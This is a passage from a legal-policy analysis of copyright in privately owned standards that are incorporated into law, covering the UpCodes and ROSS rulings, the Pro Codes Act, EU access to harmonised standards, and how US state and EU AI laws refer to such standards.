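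UpCodes had evidence that PDF sales of the individual standards fell significantly after ASTM updated them. Restrepo inferred that demand for old editions was probably low compared with demand for current ones. Because the industry revises its standards faster than legislators revise the law, he described an "atypical scenario" in which a free copy could replace the original without taking over ASTM's market.

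The Copyright Alliance calls the inference speculative and argues that old and new standards do not have separate markets. A film still has a market two years after its release. The sales figures make the inference more than speculation, but they cover single PDFs and are little evidence about subscribers, who may value an archive of old editions. The court also did not separately discuss the one standard that ASTM had not updated. UpCodes was giving away the current edition of that standard, so the argument about outdated texts does not apply to it.

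The court then weighed the public benefits. Builders need the text, as do residents whom the building code protects, officials who enforce it, journalists who report on enforcement and people who want to change it. ASTM said it would give a standard to anyone who could not afford one, but the judges found the procedure opaque and saw no evidence that anyone had used it to get any of these ten standards.

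But the public would also suffer if copying cost ASTM so much that it wrote fewer or worse standards. Restrepo took this risk seriously but lacked the figures to say how likely it was. He called the fourth factor "equivocal", but the other three favoured UpCodes, so it was likely to win.

The court's view of the first factor, the purpose of the use, influenced two of the others. UpCodes could copy entire standards because its purpose required it, and because the use was transformative, the court refused to presume serious market harm. The Alliance is therefore right that the fair use ruling depended largely on the finding about purpose. If a later court rejects that finding, UpCodes's remaining arguments will be considerably weaker.

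### What the preliminary ruling leaves undecided

Because ASTM had asked for an order before trial, the parties had exchanged only limited evidence, and the Third Circuit reviewed Brody's factual findings deferentially. *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, an entry in the U.S. Copyright Office's index of fair use cases, therefore records the outcome as a "preliminary finding". The Copyright Alliance expected the case to continue in the trial court, where ASTM could still win with proof of cancelled subscriptions or a better account of what its building-code package contains.

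UpCodes had been less successful in California, in *National Fire Protection Association v. UpCodes* (2024), which the parties later settled. The trial court found that UpCodes used free content to draw people to its website and then turned some of them into paying customers. ASTM quoted this finding to the Third Circuit to show that UpCodes' use was commercial.

Restrepo gave it little weight, partly because ASTM had not explained what evidence supported it. The procedure was also different. UpCodes had asked the California court to decide fair use without a trial, so the judge had to draw every reasonable inference in the association's favour. In Pennsylvania, ASTM was seeking the injunction, so it had to show that it would probably succeed. An uncertain record therefore hurt UpCodes in California but helped it in Pennsylvania, even though UpCodes had to prove fair use in both cases.

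The two decisions are therefore compatible. They also show that a company with the same business model in two cases can get different results, even before either court has heard all the evidence.

### *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built an AI search engine for court decisions, soon tried to extend the UpCodes ruling. Thomson Reuters had sued ROSS for copying headnotes from its legal database, Westlaw. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a decision, written by Westlaw's editors. ROSS's contractors had used thousands of them to write questions for about 25,000 training memos.

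ROSS's appeal was already before the Third Circuit when the court decided UpCodes. On 27 April 2026, the court ordered both sides to explain what effect, if any, the new decision had (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, 2026). ROSS Intelligence (2026) replied that fair use "encourages an innovator to copy available legal standards when building a new research platform". At the hearing in June, its lawyer went further and argued that UpCodes called for an immediate ruling in ROSS's favour (Third Circuit transcript, 2026).

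In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, decided on 29 September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair. ROSS had hoped to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose".

The result is easy to reconcile with UpCodes. Headnotes describe the law but do not bind anyone, so ROSS could not argue that it had to copy them to publish the law. It already had about ten million uncopyrighted court opinions, and its contractors used the headnotes because they were an "easy way" to frame questions. The evidence of competition was also much stronger than in UpCodes, since ROSS ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw and some law firms switched.

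One panel of the Third Circuit cannot overrule another, so ROSS did not overturn UpCodes. But the decision does rule out the broad reading that ROSS's lawyers proposed, under which anyone building a new legal research tool could copy legal material from an existing one. It may also help ASTM. If the evidence shows that ASTM's building-code package and UpCodes' library do much the same job for the same customers, ASTM can argue that UpCodes, like ROSS, is a direct competitor with a highly similar purpose.

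### How fair use differs from *Veeck* in practice

Under *Veeck*, someone who copies an enacted model code has to show what the government enacted and present it as law. The copier's reasons and the owner's loss do not matter. Under fair use, the copier has to justify the copying, which may be difficult without favourable evidence about the market. The standards body holds much of that evidence, such as sales by edition and the number of cancelled subscriptions, and a small website may have to go through costly litigation to get it.

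How the copier makes money also matters more under fair use than under *Veeck*, which protected even the companies that sold Canadian codes. A publisher who sold copies of ASTM's standards in Philadelphia would be in a worse position than UpCodes, because it would be charging for the text itself. It might still argue that it was publishing the law, but it could not rely on the main reason the Third Circuit gave for discounting UpCodes' commercial side.

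An engineering firm that puts its one copy on an internal network could not rely on UpCodes' argument about informing the public, because it uses the text much as ASTM's customers normally do. It could argue that its engineers need the exact text to comply, but the UpCodes decision does not settle whether that need is enough for fair use when ASTM sells licences for the same use.

For fair use, it also matters which edition is copied. *Veeck* applies equally to old and new codes, but the evidence that ASTM's losses were limited came from standards it had already replaced. A copier's case may be weakest when a law always adopts the latest edition, as the federal rule on electronic medical billing does with the AMA's codes, because every copy of the law is then also a copy of the product the owner is currently selling. PatientRightsAdvocate.org, which wants to post the AMA's 2026 codes, can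 make the same public-access argument as UpCodes, but it cannot say that buyers have switched to a newer edition.

A government that keeps its rules up to date may make copying them harder to defend as fair use. Builders and doctors would have more reason to read the current text, but free copies of it would also take more sales from its owner.

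## Free to read or free to copy, and who pays for the standard

Fair use lets an outsider such as UpCodes copy a standard over its owner's objection. A legislature can also require the owner or the government to let people see any standard that the law adopts. That gives the public a right to read the text, but not necessarily to copy it.

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) already lets anyone read its codes online for free. In *Statement of Jim Pauley*, its president, Pauley (2026), called the argument about access a "manufactured crisis". He thinks the real dispute is whether others may "copy, redistribute, repackage, and monetize" standards without permission. That describes the lawsuits well, but it leaves out people who don't run a rival business and still need to do more than read the standard, such as an engineer who wants to print a page for a building site or an auditor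 who needs to quote a clause.

### The "reasonably available" rule

Federal agencies normally have to print their rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. An agency generally cannot enforce anything it leaves out against a person who had no actual notice of it. Section 552(a)(1) of title 5 of the US Code, part of the Freedom of Information Act, makes an exception for outside texts that a rule incorporates by reference. Such a text counts as published if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected thereby" and the Director of the Federal Register has approved the incorporation.

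Under 1 C.F.R. Part 51, an agency has to discuss how the standard is reasonably available and explain how interested people can get it. In 2014, the Office of the Federal Register decided against also requiring agencies to ensure free online access. According to Pauley, the Office thought such a requirement would make it harder for agencies to rely on private standards, which federal policy directs them to use.

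A standard can therefore be reasonably available even if people have to buy it. NFPA charges professionals less than $170 for a copy of any one of its works, including the 900-page National Electrical Code. That is not much for an electrician who uses the book every day, but a small builder may need dozens of standards, and the rule does not settle whether reasonably priced standards are still reasonably available to someone who must buy many of them. The rule also protects only "the class of persons affected", which clearly includes a manufacturer but may not include a journalist investigating that manufacturer.

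The rule's biggest gap is that it applies only to federal regulations. State and local governments enact most building and fire codes, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they have their own policies on access. The rule would not have helped Peter Veeck, who had to rely on the town clerk in Anna, and it does not help a contractor in Philadelphia.

### What a reading room leaves out

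Many standards bodies partly fill this gap with online reading rooms, websites that display a standard for free but usually block printing and downloading. A reading room is enough for someone with one simple question, such as an inspector who wants to look up the minimum wall thickness of a steel pile in ASTM A252.

A read-only website works less well for an engineer who has to find every requirement that affects a design, because that takes a full-text search, often across several documents. A site manager may want to mark up the text and give it to the crew. Band, who represented two library associations at the same hearing as Pauley, listed other things a read-only website can prevent, including translating a standard, analysing it with software and sharing it with colleagues. Stout (2025) writes in *SDOs, Copyright, and the Threat of Surreptitious Compulsory Licensing* that the D.C.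 Circuit found the standards bodies' reading rooms inadequate in 2023, partly for such reasons.

Libraries also want to preserve old editions, which means making copies. If a building collapses, lawyers may need the standard that applied when it was built fifteen years earlier. They may have trouble finding it if the standards body has replaced that edition on its website and nobody else was allowed to keep a copy.

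A critic who quotes two sentences from a reading room probably has a good fair use defence. But many of these websites require users to accept terms of service, and Band warned that these terms could prohibit copying that copyright law allows. In a 2024 dispute over data from the social network X, a federal court in California held that copyright law overrode a claim based on a website's terms, but other courts have not widely adopted that view. The critic might therefore win on copyright and still face a claim for breach of contract, as Veeck did over his disks.

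### The Pro Codes Act, clause by clause

A bill in Congress would make the reading room a condition of copyright. Four senators from both parties introduced the Pro Codes Act of 2026, S. 4145, on 19 March 2026, as reported in IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats* (2026). The House version, H.R. 4072, dates from June 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026) would add a new section 123 to the Copyright Act, with these main terms:

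- A standard is "incorporated by reference" when a federal, state, local or municipal law refers to all or part of it without copying its text.
- The owner must be an organization that develops voluntary consensus standards through procedures with openness, a balance of interests, due process and appeals.
- The standard keeps its copyright if the owner puts all the incorporated portions online for free. The owner has a "reasonable period of time" to do this after it learns, or should have learned, of the incorporation.
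- The free version needs a searchable table of contents and index, or something equivalent, on a website that meets federal accessibility rules for people with disabilities.
- The owner may require readers to open an account and accept terms of service, but it may not charge them or use their personal information without their express consent.
- Anyone who claims that the owner has not met these conditions has to prove it.

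The bill would replace the rule in *Veeck* for a code that a town adopts by reference. It would not apply if the town printed the code in its own ordinance, though residents would have the same duties. Under the bill, publishing a law and a standard together does not change the standard's status, so UpCodes could not avoid the section by combining the two on one page.

The bill's definition of incorporation covers any reference to a standard, including one that imposes no duty on anybody. Courts have not held that a bare mention ends copyright, so for standards that are only mentioned, the bill's main effect would be a new duty to post them. But the definition may miss indirect incorporation. Philadelphia adopts A252 only through the International Building Code, and standards bodies dispute whether that code is the "text" of a law. ASTM might have to argue that the building code is the text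 of Philadelphia's law in order to get the bill's protection for A252.

It is also unclear what would happen to an owner that never posted its standard. Under the bill, an owner that complies keeps its copyright, but the bill does not expressly provide that an owner that fails to comply loses it. On one reading, existing law would simply apply, and that differs between circuits. The clause on proof suggests instead that the owner would lose its copyright, because it refers to the requirements "for retaining copyright protection". Most people on both sides of the debate have assumed this harsher reading.

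The bill does not mention fair use, so UpCodes could accept that ASTM's copyright is valid and still defend its website with the argument that succeeded in the Third Circuit. Gesmer and Updegrove, who support the bill, think this omission could make it largely ineffective. They want Congress to rule out a fair use defence whenever the owner has complied with the posting rules, although they acknowledge this might raise constitutional questions. Even without such a clause, the bill could make fair use harder to prove. Band thinks the bill's findings on the benefits of copyright might influence a court, and a free official copy would weaken the argument that the public needs an unofficial one.

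### The hearing on 21 April 2026

The House subcommittee on intellectual property heard four witnesses on the bill two weeks after the UpCodes decision. Two supported it and two opposed it, for opposite reasons. *US House bill on code standard copyrights divides industry* (Robertson, 2026) described the hearing as contentious and "mired in the fine details" of the standards business.

Pauley's case for the bill was mainly about money and independence. Volunteers serve on NFPA's more than 250 technical committees, but NFPA pays for staff, editing, computer systems and hundreds of multi-day meetings. It covers these costs by selling and licensing its standards. It takes no money from the industries its standards affect and does not charge for committee seats. Pauley argued that if NFPA lost its sales, the money would have to come from taxpayers or from companies with an interest in weaker rules.

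In *Statement of Keith Kupferschmid*, Kupferschmid (2026) supported the bill on behalf of the Copyright Alliance and wanted Congress to replace the courts' case-by-case decisions with one national rule. He inaccurately said that the only difference the Third Circuit found between the two uses was that UpCodes charged nothing. The court had relied on how UpCodes organized the standards by jurisdiction and kept the legally binding editions.

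Kupferschmid also said the bill might conflict with the Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright. The convention does not let countries make copyright in foreign works depend on formalities such as registration, and a duty to post a standard online might count as one. Exempting foreign owners would avoid the problem but would put American standards bodies at a disadvantage. He suggested that an owner who failed to post a standard should keep the copyright but be unable to enforce it. This would resemble the doctrine of copyright misuse, which stopped the AMA from enforcing its copyright but left the copyright in place.

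Libraries and digital-rights groups oppose the bill because they think it would give the public too little. Band argued that the free versions would be too limited for people to understand and discuss the rules that bind them, and that Congress cannot use a copyright statute to override the public's constitutional rights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) makes a similar case in *The Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes Act (Pro Codes)*, predicting that people will have to read the law on "clunky, disorganized websites" that are often inaccessible to those who have difficulty reading print. The bill does require accessible websites, so the accessibility complaint is about whether anyone would enforce that requirement, since a reader would have to prove that the owner had broken it.

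The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which publishes safety standards for boilers, cranes and nuclear plants, opposes the bill because it thinks owners would lose too much. Delli Venneri (2026) pointed out in *Written Testimony of John Delli Venneri* that any government, even a town, could trigger the duty to post by citing an ASME standard without asking. ASME could not prevent this and would have to give the text away or risk its copyright. He argued that this might amount to taking ASME's property without compensation. The American Welding Society and SAE International, which writes aerospace and vehicle standards, also oppose the bill, according to ASME's *SDOs, Experts Agree* (2026).

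Stout, who works at the International Center for Law & Economics, developed this argument by distinguishing two kinds of standards body. Some, such as ASME and ASTM, mostly write for industry and do not depend on persuading governments to adopt their texts. Others, such as NFPA and the International Code Council, campaign for adoption and then sell copies to people who have to comply. He thinks the bill suits the second kind and hurts the first. Stout quotes NFPA's own website, which describes staff working with policymakers "to support adoption and use" of its codes, although Pauley told the subcommittee that governments turn to NFPA, "not the other way around".

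ASME's complaint about the trigger is fair, because the bill treats owners that never asked for their standards to be adopted the same as those that lobbied for it. Stout's description of the bill as "compulsory licensing at zero price" is less convincing, because a compulsory licence lets other people use the work, while this bill would only let them read it on the owner's website.

The bill's critics also need to compare it with current law. The D.C. Circuit has already allowed a website to offer whole ASTM standards for download, which threatens sales more than a read-only page does. Stout himself thinks that public access to the standards of bodies like ASME is "very likely already covered under fair use", which is hard to reconcile with his warning that the bill would erase their revenue. The bill would affect more standards than fair use does, because its duty to post would cover every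 standard that a law cited, not only those that someone chose to copy.

Congress has not passed any version of the bill. The House Judiciary Committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but a motion to pass it on the House floor that July did not get the required two-thirds majority. PolicySoup's tracking pages for the current bills, *S. 4145 (119th) Congressional Activities* and *H.R. 4072 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, list both as still in committee. The bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

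### Would free copying end standards-writing?

Supporters of stronger copyright often warn that standards bodies could not survive free copying. Kupferschmid told the subcommittee that the development of new standards "could slow or cease altogether". To test this claim for a particular body, one would need to know three things:

1. how much it earns from selling and licensing standards
2. what share of that comes from the editions that laws have incorporated
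3. how many buyers of those editions would stop paying if free copies were available

Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of the loss. The published figures cover only the first:

| Standards body | Published figure | What else the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| SBCCI | About $3 million of $9 million annual income came from code sales | Sales of codes and editions that no government had adopted |
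| ASTM | About 70% of revenue comes from selling standards | Sales of standards that no law mentions, and of newer editions than the law requires |
| AMA | $296.4 million from books and digital content in 2025 | Any publications other than its billing codes |

The AMA's figure comes from Becker's *Group sues AMA over Medicare billing codes*. PatientRightsAdvocate.org says the billing codes account for most of the $296.4 million, but it is suing the AMA and has an interest in saying so. The AMA is probably the most exposed of the three, because the edition it currently sells is always the one the law requires.

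SBCCI's figure means it could have lost at most a third of its income to free copying, and only if every code it sold had been law somewhere and every buyer had switched to a free copy. That would have hurt, but SBCCI would still have had its income from other sources. ASTM gets a much smaller share of its income from sources other than publications. Stout puts ASTM's share from publications even higher, at 85%, though his source dates from 1996.

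*Veeck*, the ruling that allowed free copying, did not end the writing of model codes, even though it applies to the texts most clearly written to become law. Anyone in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi has been able to rely on it since 2002. SBCCI merged with two other regional bodies to form the International Code Council, which earned $25 million from publications in 2004, while NFPA earned $58 million. The Council still writes model codes, and in October 2025 it was charging $203 for a paperback of its 2021 building code. But *Veeck* binds federal courts only in those three states, and nobody has published sales figures that would show how much the Council lost there.

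People evidently keep buying texts they can read for free. A contractor may want a book on site, better search tools, or the assurance that a copy is accurate and complete. Pauley acknowledged that his organization, NFPA, earns money from "professional formats" while it offers free reading. This is good evidence that free reading would not destroy sales, at least for a code that electricians use every day. ASME might do worse, because an engineer who needs a specialized standard for one calculation may read the relevant page online and never buy a copy.

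NFPA's experience is weaker evidence about free copying than about free reading. If rivals may copy the text, they can also do what UpCodes does and sell the extra features that a standards body relies on for income. This is why NFPA can support free reading and still regard UpCodes as a serious threat.

EFF answers that the volunteers who write the standards do not need copyright as an incentive. That is true, but NFPA still has to pay for staff and meetings. Band argues more convincingly that companies need common standards and would rather write the rules themselves than have a government do it, so they would have reason to fund the work even without copyright. They might not fund all of it, though. Stout suspects that sales of a few popular standards pay for many specialized ones, although he admits that no one has published the sales data to confirm this. If he is right, free copying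 of the popular standards could end some of the specialized ones.

On this evidence, free copying would be more likely to change who pays for standards than to stop organizations from writing them. That change could still do harm, because a fire code funded by the makers of sprinklers or batteries might look much the same but give their interests more weight.

The best evidence would come from the standards bodies, which know their sales by edition and could separate out sales of the editions named in laws. ASTM did not do this in the UpCodes case, although it had good reason to. H.R. 4009, a House bill otherwise almost identical to H.R. 4072, would require a federal study of what governments spend on access to incorporated standards. The study would be useful, but it would not show how much standards bodies earn from other buyers.

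### Other ways to pay

If sales fell, a standards body could charge more for membership or for taking part in its committees. This is the simplest alternative, and it would allow free copying. But it would favor large companies, which can afford more seats, and researchers and consumer groups, who often argue for stricter rules, might drop out.

Governments could instead pay for the standards they adopt. The Congressional Research Service describes a scheme in which incorporation would reduce or end the copyright, but the government would owe the owner a fixed royalty. A government that saves the cost of writing a rule can afford to pay something for it. The royalty would also address ASME's complaint about uninvited adoption. The main difficulty is setting the price. A small town might keep an outdated code to avoid a high royalty, but a low one would leave the owner little better off than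 under free copying.

Another version would let republishers such as UpCodes post any incorporated standard without permission if they paid a royalty set by law. The standards body would then share in the income of a business built on its text. But a royalty that a company could easily afford might be too much for a volunteer like Veeck, so Congress would probably need to set a lower rate, or none, for non-commercial websites.

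Band proposed that agencies print the text of standards in their regulations instead of incorporating it by reference, now that printing costs hardly matter. The agency would first ask for a free licence, which he expects most standards bodies to grant because they want governments to adopt their work. That seems optimistic for a body that depends on sales, as SBCCI's ban on reprinting suggests. If the owner refused, the agency could pay, choose another standard, or copy the text anyway and compensate the owner. This approach would leave no doubt that people could copy the rule.

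A more modest option is to keep the Pro Codes Act's bargain but require more of the owner. *An Updated Pro Codes Act*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, argues for a version of the bill that adds provisions on access. Congress could, for instance, require full-text search and let readers print or quote the passages they need to comply, while still prohibiting rival editions. That would meet most of engineers' and auditors' needs without letting UpCodes sell its own version, but it would not satisfy people who believe nobody should control the publication of the law.

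### The European route

A case under the European Union's law on access to official documents established a right to read harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. A product built to a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with EU law. Manufacturers may prove compliance in other ways, but following the standard is usually easier.

Public.Resource.Org and an Irish non-profit, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice overturned the General Court's ruling. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding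 public interest in disclosing the four requested.

In the American cases, *Veeck* and the UpCodes case, someone had already copied a standard and the court had to decide whether the owner could stop it. The Court of Justice instead decided whether a public institution had to hand over a document in its possession. A person can win that kind of case without gaining the right to republish the document.

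The applicants had also argued that harmonised standards cannot have copyright at all, and the Court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, had agreed with much of that argument. The Court did not rule on it because the public-interest ground was enough to decide the case. *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), a statement from CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies, welcomed this and said the judgment did not call their copyright into question. That overstates the decision, which left open whether the standards can have copyright.

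The standards bodies have a stronger argument about what people may do with a disclosed standard. The EU's access rules leave existing copyright law in place, and that law may stop the recipient from reproducing the text. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reports that the applicants' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of the European system, because national standards bodies could hardly go on selling what the Commission had to give away. Both sides may be right, since the copyright could survive while sales of the standards decline.

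Obtaining a standard can still take time. In one later request, the Commission missed its legal deadline and first replied in November 2024, more than three months after the applicant complained about the delay. Its decision on the request records its explanation that the standards were available on a website to anyone who logged in with an EU account (European Commission, 2025). For one standard on environmental labels, it had only the cover and foreword in English. The right of access covers documents that the Commission holds, so it does not guarantee the full text in a language the reader understands.

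ISO and the IEC sued the Commission in the General Court on 6 December 2024 over its decision to release some of their international standards that Europe has adopted as its own. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them, considered separately whether the public interest justified disclosing international standards, and assessed the possible harm to international relations. The case appears to be pending.

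The difficulty with their second argument is that when a European standard repeats an ISO text word for word, a manufacturer needs that text just as much as one written in Europe. But ISO has a practical reason to resist, since it sells the same text worldwide, and a free European copy could reduce sales in countries where the standard has no legal role. IBF Solutions, a product-safety company, warns that Europe might find it harder to adopt international standards while ISO and the IEC still charge for them, and suggests that the Commission could make up for the lost income. That would shift some of the cost from the companies that buy standards to European taxpayers, and give the Commission, which already decides which harmonised standards to request, more influence over the organizations that write them.

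## How AI laws use private standards

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to follow a privately owned frontier-AI safety standard. Such a standard would be a written set of requirements or tests for managing severe risks from those models. By contrast, a contractor driving steel piles in Philadelphia has to follow ASTM A252, a privately owned standard.

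AI laws do mention standards, but they can give them several kinds of legal force:

- A duty to comply makes it unlawful to depart from the standard.
- A presumption of conformity treats a firm that follows the standard as meeting the law's own requirements, unless someone proves otherwise. The firm may also comply in another way.
- A safe harbour or defence protects a firm from liability if it follows the standard, without requiring it to.
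- A duty to explain makes a firm publish how it uses standards but lets it choose them.
- A duty to undergo an audit brings in whatever standards auditors have to use.

### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later. All three laws put their main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

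Each of these developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same words. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a little more, as the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" this.

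These are duties to explain, so a developer could probably comply by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and found it little help in testing for biological risks. "Incorporating" here means that the developer brings a standard into its own document. This is not incorporation by reference, because the legislature does not name a standard.

The three states are stricter about the framework itself, which a developer must follow once it has written one. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure "to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and up to $3 million for each later one. A private standard can therefore become enforceable against a company that promises in its framework to follow it. For example, if a developer's framework committed it to ISO/IEC 42001, the Illinois attorney general could treat a departure from that standard as a breach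 of the framework.

This resembles indirect incorporation, since the law refers to the framework and the framework refers to the standard. But here a company makes the second reference, and only that company is bound. It can also remove the reference by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The text with the most legal force under these laws is therefore one that each developer writes for itself.

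### Could these states adopt a private standard later?

New York and Illinois let a developer meet some of its duties by following a federal document the state has designated as equivalent. Only "federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents" qualify, so neither state can designate an ISO standard this way. New York's version covers only safety incident reporting. Illinois's covers the whole Act, but the federal document must also require independent audits.

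A private standard could still enter the state law through a designated federal document that adopted it. A developer would choose whether to declare that it will follow the document, but once it does, failing to meet the document's requirements violates the state law.

New York's new AI office can also make rules "to implement the provisions" of the RAISE Act, including further reporting or publication requirements. This power probably lets the office prescribe a format for incident reports, perhaps using a privately owned set of codes. It is less clear that the office could require a model to pass a particular safety test.

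In California, standards may influence which companies the law covers. Every year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the definitions should reflect "widely accepted national and international standards", among other things. The department only makes recommendations to the legislature, so a standards body could not change the law's scope by revising a standard.

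### The Illinois audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

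The Act does not identify those standards. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is an established term for rules on auditing financial statements. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a private professional body, writes and owns the version for companies that are not publicly traded. These rules could help an auditor decide how much evidence to collect, but not whether a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities are sound. The legislature may have meant the accounting rules or whatever methods competent AI auditors come to accept.

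Another candidate is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which sets requirements for organizations that audit and certify AI management systems. ISO and the IEC own it, as they do ISO/IEC 42001. Both standards concern how a company organizes its work, and an auditor checking safeguards against biological misuse would need something more specific.

Under this wording, a private standard could gain legal force without any official choosing it. If most auditors adopted the same document, an auditor who ignored it might struggle to show that the audit met "generally accepted" standards. The duty would fall on the auditor, but the developer would have to prepare for an audit under that document.

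Auditors may also need to quote a standard. Their reports must describe the audit's methodology and any material failures to comply, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. An auditor who used an ISO standard would need ISO's additional licence for reports or would have to paraphrase the requirements.

### The defence in Texas

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits conduct such as developing AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, and has little to do with frontier safety. A company that cannot fix a violation faces a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

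The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it "substantially complies with the most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the profile as a supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework. Compliance with "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" also counts. That presumably includes ISO/IEC 42001, though the Act does not name it.

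Following NIST's framework or a similar one does not give a company the Texas defence if it learns of its violation from the attorney general. A company that discovers the violation through testing or user feedback can get the defence without following any framework. *Incentives or Obligations?*, a comparison of such state laws by Rafal Fryc of the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the provision as a defence for companies that comply with such a framework, but omits the important condition about how the company learns of its violation.

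The phrase "most recent version" lets NIST change what the defence requires without a vote in Texas. The federal rule on electronic medical billing works similarly, except that a private body, the AMA, controls the updates.

### The duty that Colorado repealed

Colorado came closer to making a private standard compulsory. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in decisions about jobs or loans. A company using one needed a risk management programme that "must be reasonable considering" NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework.

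That wording made ISO/IEC 42001 one of several factors for judging whether a programme was reasonable, along with the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. It did not require companies to follow the standard. A company could have used NIST's free framework instead, without buying the ISO text.

The same law also gave a defence to companies that discovered and cured a violation. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, one version of that defence required compliance with NIST's framework "and Standard ISO/IEC 42001". Read literally, this wording means that a company relying on that version would have needed both documents.

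None of this took effect. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, Colorado's attorney general said he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. It requires companies to tell people when automated systems influence important decisions about them and, in some cases, to offer human review. It does not mention AI standards from NIST, ISO or anyone else. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

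Other states have kept or considered similar provisions. Montana requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes account of outside standards. Fryc also describes two bills that would go further. New York's S 1169 would require a policy that conforms to NIST's framework or to another standard that the attorney general designates. Companies would then have to comply with a standard, not just consider it, and the attorney general might be able to make a privately owned document one of the permitted options. Washington State's HB 2157 would presume that a company complied if it followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

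### Federal policy and the courts

No federal law in the United States sets safety standards for frontier models. The country relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). NIST's framework is part of that guidance. A Trump administration executive order challenges state AI laws but does not replace them with a federal standard.

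*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that federal agencies should be able to start formal standard-setting and "hold companies to those standards". It suggests that agencies could draw on practices that emerge from the industry's own commitments. Whether the standards were copyrighted could then depend on who wrote them. Requirements written by agency staff would have no US copyright, but an agency that adopted a private body's document would face the questions raised by A252.

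A voluntary standard can also matter in court without any statute, because judges in negligence cases often accept industry standards as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. A company can still show that it was careful without following the standard, and following it doesn't guarantee a win. In one of the decisions Fryc quotes, the court called advisory guidelines "not conclusive", so he goes too far in concluding that frameworks such as NIST's and ISO's are becoming "de facto legal requirements". But the possibility of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to buy and follow a standard that no law requires.

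### The European presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act gives standards a more formal role. It sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Under Article 40, a system that meets such a standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements the standard covers. A standard gets this effect in four steps:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a standard.
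2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, prepares a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
3. CEN and CENELEC approve the final text, and their national members publish and sell it.
4. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which starts the presumption.

The Official Journal prints a harmonised standard's title and number but not its text, even though the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in case C-588/21 P. Readers therefore have to find the text elsewhere, as they do with standards incorporated by reference in the United States.

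The standards for AI are far from finished. CEN and CENELEC published their first standard for the AI Act in July 2026, on how providers of high-risk systems organize and document quality control. CEPA reported that the standard still needed the Commission's formal recognition before companies could benefit from the presumption. The EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028. The delay gives JTC 21 more time and means few companies need the presumption yet.

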